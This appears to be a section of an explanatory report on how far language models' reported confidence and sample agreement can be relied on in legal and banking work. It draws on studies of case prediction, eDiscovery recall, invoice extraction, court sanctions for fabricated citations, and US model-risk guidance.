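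Different models can also agree on a point that experts dispute. In *A Two-Phase Stability Study of LLM Judges and Bar Council Examiners* (2026), three trained examiners and 26 language models marked the same 15 answers from Thai bar exams. Where the marking rules gave no guidance, the examiners split between two coherent readings. Twenty-two of the models matched or came close to the majority reading, and none reproduced the minority one. A lawyer who consulted all 26 would probably have concluded that the point was settled.

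*Calibrated Trust, Not Sharper Prediction* (Saka, 2026) directly measured calibration on case outcomes. The study gave Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 the facts of 200 cases from the European Court of Human Rights and asked for the probability that the Court had found a violation. The Court had found one in half of the cases.

| Measure | Claude Opus 4.8 | GPT-5.5 | Word frequencies, no language model |
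|---|---|---|---|
| AUROC, violation or no violation | 0.830 | 0.851 | 0.837 |
| Calibration error | 0.158 | 0.205 | – |

AUROC here measures how well the probability separates cases with a violation from cases without one. The language models did no better than a simple statistical model that used only word frequencies in the facts. A firm that wanted 95% accuracy could have released almost none of Opus's predictions. The facts also came from the Court's own judgments, so a lawyer with a pending case would have less information.

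Saka, who works for a legal AI company, also reports a tuned system that was right on 96.8% of the cases it decided alone. It decided only 14% of the 1,000 cases, and predicting a violation every time would have been right on 89.8% of them. The language models had scored only the 200 cases, so this result must come from the word-frequency scores. It supports setting a threshold by testing. *The Craft of Selective Prediction* (2024), an earlier study, also explored that approach with older models. Saka's result is not evidence about a language model's reported confidence.

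No published study appears to have tested confidence-weighted selection among sampled answers on legal questions. The closest evidence is an unweighted vote on the LSAT, the entrance exam for US law schools, which tests reasoning and reading more than legal knowledge. In *AI Achieves a Perfect LSAT Score* (2026), a vote over five runs corrected 18 of GPT-5's first answers to 1,037 questions and made no correct answer wrong. When a model got a question wrong, all five runs typically gave the same wrong answer, and in those cases weighting the votes by confidence could not have changed the result.

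### Sorting documents and clauses

In US lawsuits, each side must hand over documents that are *responsive*, meaning relevant to the other side's request. Lawyers have long used software to find them in large collections, a practice called technology-assisted review. They can test the result without relying on the software's own confidence:

1. Draw a random sample from the whole collection.
2. Have an expert decide which sampled documents are responsive, without seeing the software's labels.
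3. Calculate *recall*, the share of the responsive documents that the software found.
4. Scale up the number it missed to the whole collection.

Cormack and Grossman (2026), in *Comparing GenAI to Machine Learning and Manual Review for eDiscovery*, reanalysed a law firm's test on 45,004 documents from opioid litigation. An expert read a random 1,000 and judged 73 responsive. One process used aiR, a generative AI tool. The other used an older machine-learning tool and kept only those documents that contract lawyers also judged responsive. The counts below follow from the recall and precision they report:

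| Measure | aiR | Older tool plus contract lawyers |
|---|---|---|
| Responsive documents found, out of 73 | 64 | 47 |
| Recall (95% interval) | 88% (78–94%) | 64% (52–75%) |
| Responsive share of the documents left out | 1.2% | 3.0% |
| Estimated number missed in the collection | about 400 | about 1,200 |

A low share of responsive documents among those left out can be misleading. Only 3% of the documents the older process left out were responsive, yet it missed more than a third of all the responsive documents. Lawyers therefore also need to know recall, the share of all responsive documents that the process found.

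The comparison doesn't show that aiR is the better tool. When Cormack and Grossman also applied the contract lawyers' decisions to aiR's selection, its recall fell to 59.5%, because those lawyers had rejected 34% of the documents the expert considered responsive. Recall always depends on whose judgment counts as correct. Cormack and Grossman also promote their own machine-learning method, so they are not neutral about aiR.

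A model's reported confidence can't replace an expert's review of a random sample. Suppose a model excludes 40,000 documents and gives them an average 1% chance of being responsive. If its figures are right, it has missed about 400 responsive documents. An expert then reads 1,000 of the excluded documents at random and finds 30 responsive, which implies about 1,200 missed, with a 95% interval of roughly 840 to 1,700. This estimate is valid however bad the model's figures are. The firm can still use the figures to decide which documents to read first and where to stop, provided they rank documents well. If they rank documents badly, the sample will show low recall.

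The aiR tool sorts documents into a few categories, and Cormack and Grossman found only two workable cutoffs and no principled way to choose between them. A calibrated probability would allow a finer choice of cutoff, but the firm would still have to draw the sample.

The same test works for contract clauses. If a bank uses software to search 5,000 loan agreements for a clause restricting their sale, a lawyer can read a random sample of the agreements marked as having none. But fewer misses are tolerable here than in discovery, where lawyers weigh the cost of further review against the value of the documents it would find. A single missed clause could block the sale of a large loan, so the bank may want a person to read the largest agreements whatever the sample shows.

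### What the lawyer signs for

In July 2024, the American Bar Association (ABA) issued Formal Opinion 512, nonbinding guidance on lawyers' duties when using generative AI. The ABA warns that lawyers who rely on or submit a tool's output without an appropriate degree of independent verification could breach their duty of competence. According to LawSites (2024), the appropriate degree of verification depends on the tool and the task. A lawyer may need to check less when she uses a specialized legal tool or only wants ideas, particularly if experience with the tool gives her a reasonable basis for relying on it.

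A tested confidence figure may have some use in internal work, such as a first sort of contracts. An article in The National Law Review objects that past experience with these tools is a weak guide because they keep changing. Testing the current version on labelled examples would partly answer that objection, if the firm repeats the test after each update.

Under Rule 11 of the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure, a lawyer who signs a court filing certifies that existing law, or a serious argument for changing it, supports its legal claims. The federal appeals court in New York held in *Park v. Kim* (2024) that lawyers must read the authorities they cite and confirm that they exist. Some states are considering explicit rules. Demir reports that Texas has given preliminary approval to a rule under which signers would state that their citations, quotations and holdings are not fabricated. The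 State Bar of California has proposed a similar duty to verify.

*Flycatcher v. Affable Avenue*, a trademark case in New York, shows that repeated AI checks don't meet a lawyer's duty to read the cases he cites. The National Law Review's *From Hallucination to Sanctions* (2026) reports that 14 of the 60 cases in one of the defence lawyer's briefs did not exist. By his own account, he put the brief through three rounds of AI review but never checked the citations himself. He filed more false citations after the court demanded an explanation. In February 2026 the judge found bad faith and entered a default judgment, so his client lost the case. In October she awarded $38,877.59 in fees and costs against him. She said she did not oppose the use of AI, but that submitting cases without reading them would have broken Rule 11 even if his account were true. High confidence across ten sampled answers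 would not have excused him from reading the cases either.

A colleague's warning about errors in a draft doesn't help if nobody reads the corrected version. The Straits Times' *Courts cracking down on error-strewn AI-assisted legal briefs* (2026) describes a Louisiana lawyer whose clerk found fabricated quotes in a draft. The lawyer asked Claude to correct them and filed the result without reviewing it. He was fined $1,000 when the judge found seven more fabricated quotes.

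Review by several people can also fail if each assumes that another has checked. In an Illinois case described in Mondaq's *Sanctions For Misuse Of AI In Court Submissions Increasing Sharply*, the lawyer who had used ChatGPT knew that other partners would review her text, but the lead lawyer said he did not see checking the cases as part of his final review. The opposing side found 14 places where the cited cases did not support the point. In December 2025 the court fined the firm $50,000 and the lawyer who had used ChatGPT $10,000.

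If a draft arrives too late, its citations go unchecked, just as they do when nobody is assigned to check them. In November 2026 a Delaware judge found that three lawyers had broken professional rules over false citations, as Keckley (2026) reports in *2 Attys Fined For AI Citation Errors But Local Counsel Spared*. The judge sanctioned two but spared the local lawyer, who had received the filing at the last minute and took responsibility for its errors. A firm should therefore name one person to read each cited case and set a draft deadline that leaves enough time for that reading.

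## Financial use

A bank that asks a model for a company's revenue can check the answer against the company's filing the same day. If it asks whether a borrower will repay a loan, it may not find out for years, and it will never find out if it refuses the loan. A bank can check the model's calibration only where it can observe how often the answers are right, so the value of a confidence figure depends heavily on the task.

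| Task | When the bank learns the truth | For which cases |
|---|---|---|
| Extracting figures from filings | At once | Any case it checks |
| Clearing fraud or money-laundering alerts | Days to years later, or never | Mainly those it investigates |
| Choosing listed shares | At the end of the investment period | All, because prices are public |
| Approving loans | Years later | Only the loans it makes |

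### Questions about company filings

In *Confidently Wrong*, Wang (2026) tested how often models repeat the same wrong answer to questions about filings. The questions, from the FinQA dataset, each come with an excerpt from a large US company's filing and require a calculation, such as a percentage change. Three models, with 8 or 9 billion parameters, each answered about 6,100 questions. Wang then drew eight more samples for every wrong answer and for 1,500 of the right ones, and used them only to measure agreement, not to choose an answer by vote.

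| Model | Accuracy | Unanimous answers that were wrong | Errors that were unanimous |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 70% | 23% | 62% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 68% | 20% | 44% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 60% | 15% | 13% |

An analyst who checked only the questions on which the samples differed would miss 62% of the errors made by Qwen, the most accurate of the three models. These rates come from small models and don't carry over to frontier ones, but they again show that a model can repeat an error in every sample.

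Asking the model about its answer helped only a little. A reviewer who read the 20% of answers with the lowest P(True) would see 32% to 37% of all errors but only 7% to 23% of unanimous errors, compared with about 20% of each if she read 20% of answers at random. A classifier trained on the model's internal state did better, finding 26% to 40% of unanimous errors, but it became much less accurate when Wang trained it on FinQA and used it on a similar test, or the reverse. Wang did not test confidence stated as a number.

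In 38% to 53% of the unanimous errors, the model had the right inputs and calculated the wrong result. In another 27% to 38%, it left out at least one of the right inputs, for example by using a different year's figure. A reviewer therefore has to check both the calculation and the lines its inputs came from.

### Fields in invoices and order forms

In *Perception, Layout, and Validation*, Jin, Wang and colleagues (2026) at OCBC, a Singapore bank, tested stated confidence and agreement between runs on single fields, such as an invoice's date or total. They were testing their own method, and ran Qwen3.6-27B and Gemini-3.1-Flash-Lite five times on each document. The paper describes the reported value both as the first run's answer and as the most frequent one, so it is unclear whether they chose it by vote, but they did not weight the answers by confidence.

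The table gives the AUROC of both signals and the share of fields the bank could release without review while keeping the error rate among those fields at 5% or less. Ranges cover the two models.

| Documents | Stated confidence, AUROC | Agreement, AUROC | Released using stated confidence | Released using the combined score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real invoices | 0.70–0.74 | 0.66–0.73 | 0.1–0.3% | 28% |
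| Synthetic invoices | 0.60–0.61 | 0.54–0.61 | 0.1–1.4% | 68% |
| Advertising orders | 0.55–0.60 | 0.56–0.63 | 0.1–1.5% | 41% |

Relying on agreement among the samples also released almost no values. With five samples, the strictest rule is to require all five to match, so if more than 5% of the unanimous values are wrong, the bank cannot set a stricter threshold.

The combined score comes from a conventional statistical model that Jin and colleagues trained on labelled fields. Its inputs include the print quality, whether the value sits where that field usually appears on similar documents, and whether a second language model returned the same value. The language model's stated confidence is also an input, but only moderately useful. In one example, Gemini gave a document's print date as its issue date with 94% confidence, while the combined score was 8%.

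*Beyond Logprobs* (Kumar, 2026) reports a similar result for a product of Perfios, the software company where Kumar works. The product compares two different readings of the same invoice and adds other signals. Accuracy was 99.1% among the highest-scoring fields, compared with about 73% overall. Both methods come from people with an interest in their success, but the results suggest that a bank should look for evidence beyond the model's reported confidence.

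Some systems still rely on an untested threshold. *Leveraging LLMs for Unstructured Claims Data Analysis* (2026) describes a prototype for insurance claims that filters out extractions with confidence below a default of 0.7. Gemini's wrong date would have passed this threshold. The paper recommends regular audits against expert-checked samples, and an insurer could use those audits to set a better threshold.

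The 5% target is also loose for a bank. If an invoice has ten released fields and each is 95% likely to be right, all ten are right only about 60% of the time, assuming errors are independent. *Human-Centred, Risk-Constrained Evaluation of Financial Document Recognition* (2026) warns that a well-calibrated score for a token is not necessarily a calibrated probability for a document. A bank that pays invoices should therefore measure how often the whole invoice is right.

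### One line item, five samples

Suppose a credit analyst needs a company's interest expense. The income statement has the heading "in thousands of dollars" and shows:

| Line | Amount |
|---|---|
| Operating profit | 31,640 |
| Interest expense | 4,812 |
| Profit before tax | 26,828 |

The right answer is $4.812 million. Five samples return two different values:

| Sample | Interest expense | Reported confidence |
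|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4,812 thousand | 90% |
| 2 | 4,812 million | 95% |
| 3 | 4,812 million | 95% |
| 4 | 4,812 thousand | 90% |
| 5 | 4,812 million | 95% |

A majority vote returns $4,812 million, a thousand times too high. Weighting the votes by confidence widens the wrong value's lead from 3–2 to 285–180, and picking the most confident answer gives the same result. The wrong value has an average confidence of 95%, so a bank with a review threshold of 90% would release it. Also requiring four of the five samples to match would have caught the disagreement.

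The software checks the interest figure by subtracting it from operating profit. If interest is $4.812 million, the result is $26.828 million, which matches the statement. If interest is $4,812 million, the result is a loss of about $4.8 billion, so the software rejects that value.

However, the check fails if the model reads the whole statement in millions instead of thousands, because all three amounts are then a thousand times too high and the subtraction still works. To catch this error, the software needs an amount whose scale is already known, such as last year's interest expense or the size of the company's loans. Subtraction also can't detect two swapped expenses within the same total, and it doesn't apply to fields such as a supplier's name. Jin and colleagues found that arithmetic and format rules added little on their documents, because the wrong values were mostly in a valid format.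 The rules may help more on financial statements, which have more totals to check against.

Before counting votes, the software has to convert every value to the same unit. Otherwise it will count equal amounts, such as "4,812 thousand" and "4.812 million", as different answers. Wang's marking software could instead count different amounts as the same, because it accepted any answer that matched after multiplying or dividing by 100 or 1,000. This was sensible for percentages written as decimals, but it would have marked all five samples in the example as correct. Wang found that about 1% of FinQA answers and 3% to 5% of those on the other test were accepted matches whose unit depended on the context, mostly off by a factor of 1,000. Marking them all as errors did not change the main conclusions. A bank should still mark scale errors as wrong, since a mistake of this size could reverse a credit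 decision.

### Fraud and money-laundering alerts

Banks use software to flag unusual payments, and staff decide which alerts to investigate. A model could read an alert and recommend clearing it. An investigator can immediately check whether the model described the payments correctly, but not whether the customer is laundering money. Fraud victims often complain, so the bank learns of many missed frauds within weeks, but money laundering has no such victim, and the bank may never find out whether it was right to clear a case.

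Calibration is also a poor guide when true cases are rare. Suppose 10 of 1,000 alerts involve real laundering, and a model clears every alert with 99% confidence. The model is perfectly calibrated, because 99% of its answers are correct, but it misses all 10 laundering cases.

True cases are so rare that a random check of the cleared alerts has to be large. If 5 of 990 cleared alerts involve laundering, a sample of 100 will contain none of them about 60% of the time. Even a large check only compares the model's confidence with the investigators' conclusions, which may also be wrong.

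### Credit and investment judgements

A loan's outcome is known too late to test the model that recommended it. By the time a three-year loan ends, the provider may have replaced that model several times. Early results are also misleading, because almost every prediction of repayment looks right in the first months, when few borrowers default.

The bank could instead test the current model on old applications with known outcomes. But those outcomes may be in the model's training data, particularly if the borrower was a large company whose bankruptcy made the news. A fair test requires loans whose outcomes became known after the training data ended, so the bank would still have to wait.

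Because a bank sees repayment outcomes only for the loans it approves, a well-calibrated model can also look miscalibrated. Suppose a model gives each of 200 applicants a 70% chance of repaying. A loan officer uses information the model lacks, such as an applicant's long history with the bank, to approve the 50 who look safest, and 45 of them (90%) repay. If 70% was right for the whole group, 140 of the 200 would have repaid, including only 95 (63%) of the 150 the officer refused. If the bank raised the model's estimate to 90% to match the approved loans, it would lend to people it had good reason to refuse.

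A bank can get unbiased data on outcomes by making small loans to a random sample of the applicants it would normally refuse. This costs money, because many of them will default, and the bank still has to wait years for the results.

An investor can see how rejected shares performed, but many predictions about one market are not independent tests. If a model recommends 100 shares with 80% confidence and the whole market rises, 90 may go up, but this is little evidence of good judgement because almost any 100 shares would have done well that year.

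### Many copies of one error

Similar mistakes can do far more harm to a portfolio than their average rate suggests. Suppose a bank has a model read one clause in each of 1,000 loan agreements, and each error costs $50,000. With a 2% error rate, the bank expects 20 errors and a loss of $1 million. If the errors are independent, the bank will very rarely lose more than $1.75 million (35 errors).

Suppose 200 of the agreements use the same template. The model reads the other 800 correctly and has a 10% chance of misreading the template, which would make all 200 answers wrong. The expected number of errors is still 20, but the bank will have either no errors or 200, and 200 errors would cost it $10 million. A cost-based review threshold doesn't distinguish between the two situations because the bank applies it to each answer separately.

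When 200 loan agreements share a template, a model that misreads it may get all 200 wrong, and its reported confidence doesn't remove that risk. A stated confidence of 90% for each agreement can be well calibrated across many such templates, but the bank holds only this one. Sampling more answers may repeat the misreading. A lawyer can remove most of the risk by reading one agreement from each template before the bank relies on any of the answers. The bank can also limit how much it lends based on any one model's reading.

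### What bank supervisors ask for

For 15 years, US banks followed a Federal Reserve letter from April 2011, SR 11-7, when they tested and supervised their models. The Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026), issued jointly with two other banking agencies as SR 26-2, replaced it on 17 April. It also replaced a 2021 statement on models used against money laundering. The new guidance describes these practices:

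- independent experts with enough standing to force changes review the model
- the bank validates the model, generally before first use
- it compares the model's output with real outcomes
- it keeps monitoring performance as products, clients and markets change
- it names the people responsible for each stage
- it considers risks that several models share, such as reliance on the same data

SR 26-2 explicitly excludes generative AI, so it doesn't directly govern a chat model's answers or confidence figures. It says a bank's own risk management should determine the controls for such tools, and it sets no enforceable standards. ABA Banking Journal's *Banking agencies issue revised risk management model guidance* (2026) reports that the banking agencies plan to ask for information on how banks use AI, including generative AI.

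Part of a bank's system may still fall under the guidance. A conventional statistical model that combines several signals, like the one Jin and colleagues built, would probably count as a model, but a simple check that the lines of a statement add up would not.

In November 2026 the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks, issued a framework for examiners that covers generative AI. The framework bases the strength of controls on the consequences of a failure, not on how sophisticated the technology is (OCC, 2026). According to Legal 500's *Hallucinated Fees And Rates As A Compliance Risk* (2026), the OCC's examples put real-time credit decisions in the highest of four risk tiers and AI-assisted underwriting in the second. Greenberg Traurig's *OCC Issues AI Supervisory Framework For Generative And Agentic Systems* (2026) adds that examiners may look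 closely at systems that release payments held for suspected fraud.

The OCC's framework imposes no new requirements, but it suggests what examiners may ask. Steptoe's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework For AI And Autonomous Agents In Banking* (2026) notes that a single validation may not be enough when a model's outputs vary or its provider updates it. Examiners may also ask whether reviewers have the expertise, information and authority to reject an answer. The National Law Review's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Banks’ Use of “Super Intelligence”* says that clicking a button to approve an answer may not count as meaningful oversight.

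Neither document mentions self-reported confidence as evidence, and under the principles in SR 26-2 it could not replace validation. The bank has to compare the reported confidence with outcomes, as it would any other model output. A model that rates its own answer is also not an independent reviewer. A bank could show an examiner a record of tests on its own cases, with the share of answers that were right at each level of confidence, the version tested and the person responsible. It can build that record in weeks for extracted figures, but for loan decisions it would have to wait to see whether borrowers repaid, and explain how it allowed for the applicants it refused.

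US lenders generally have to tell applicants why they refused them credit, and a lender can't give "Likely to default, 92%" as the reason in a refusal letter. The OCC's risk tiers also depend partly on whether the bank can trace an output to a sufficient rationale. In the EU, Article 14 of the AI Act will add oversight duties for creditworthiness assessments.
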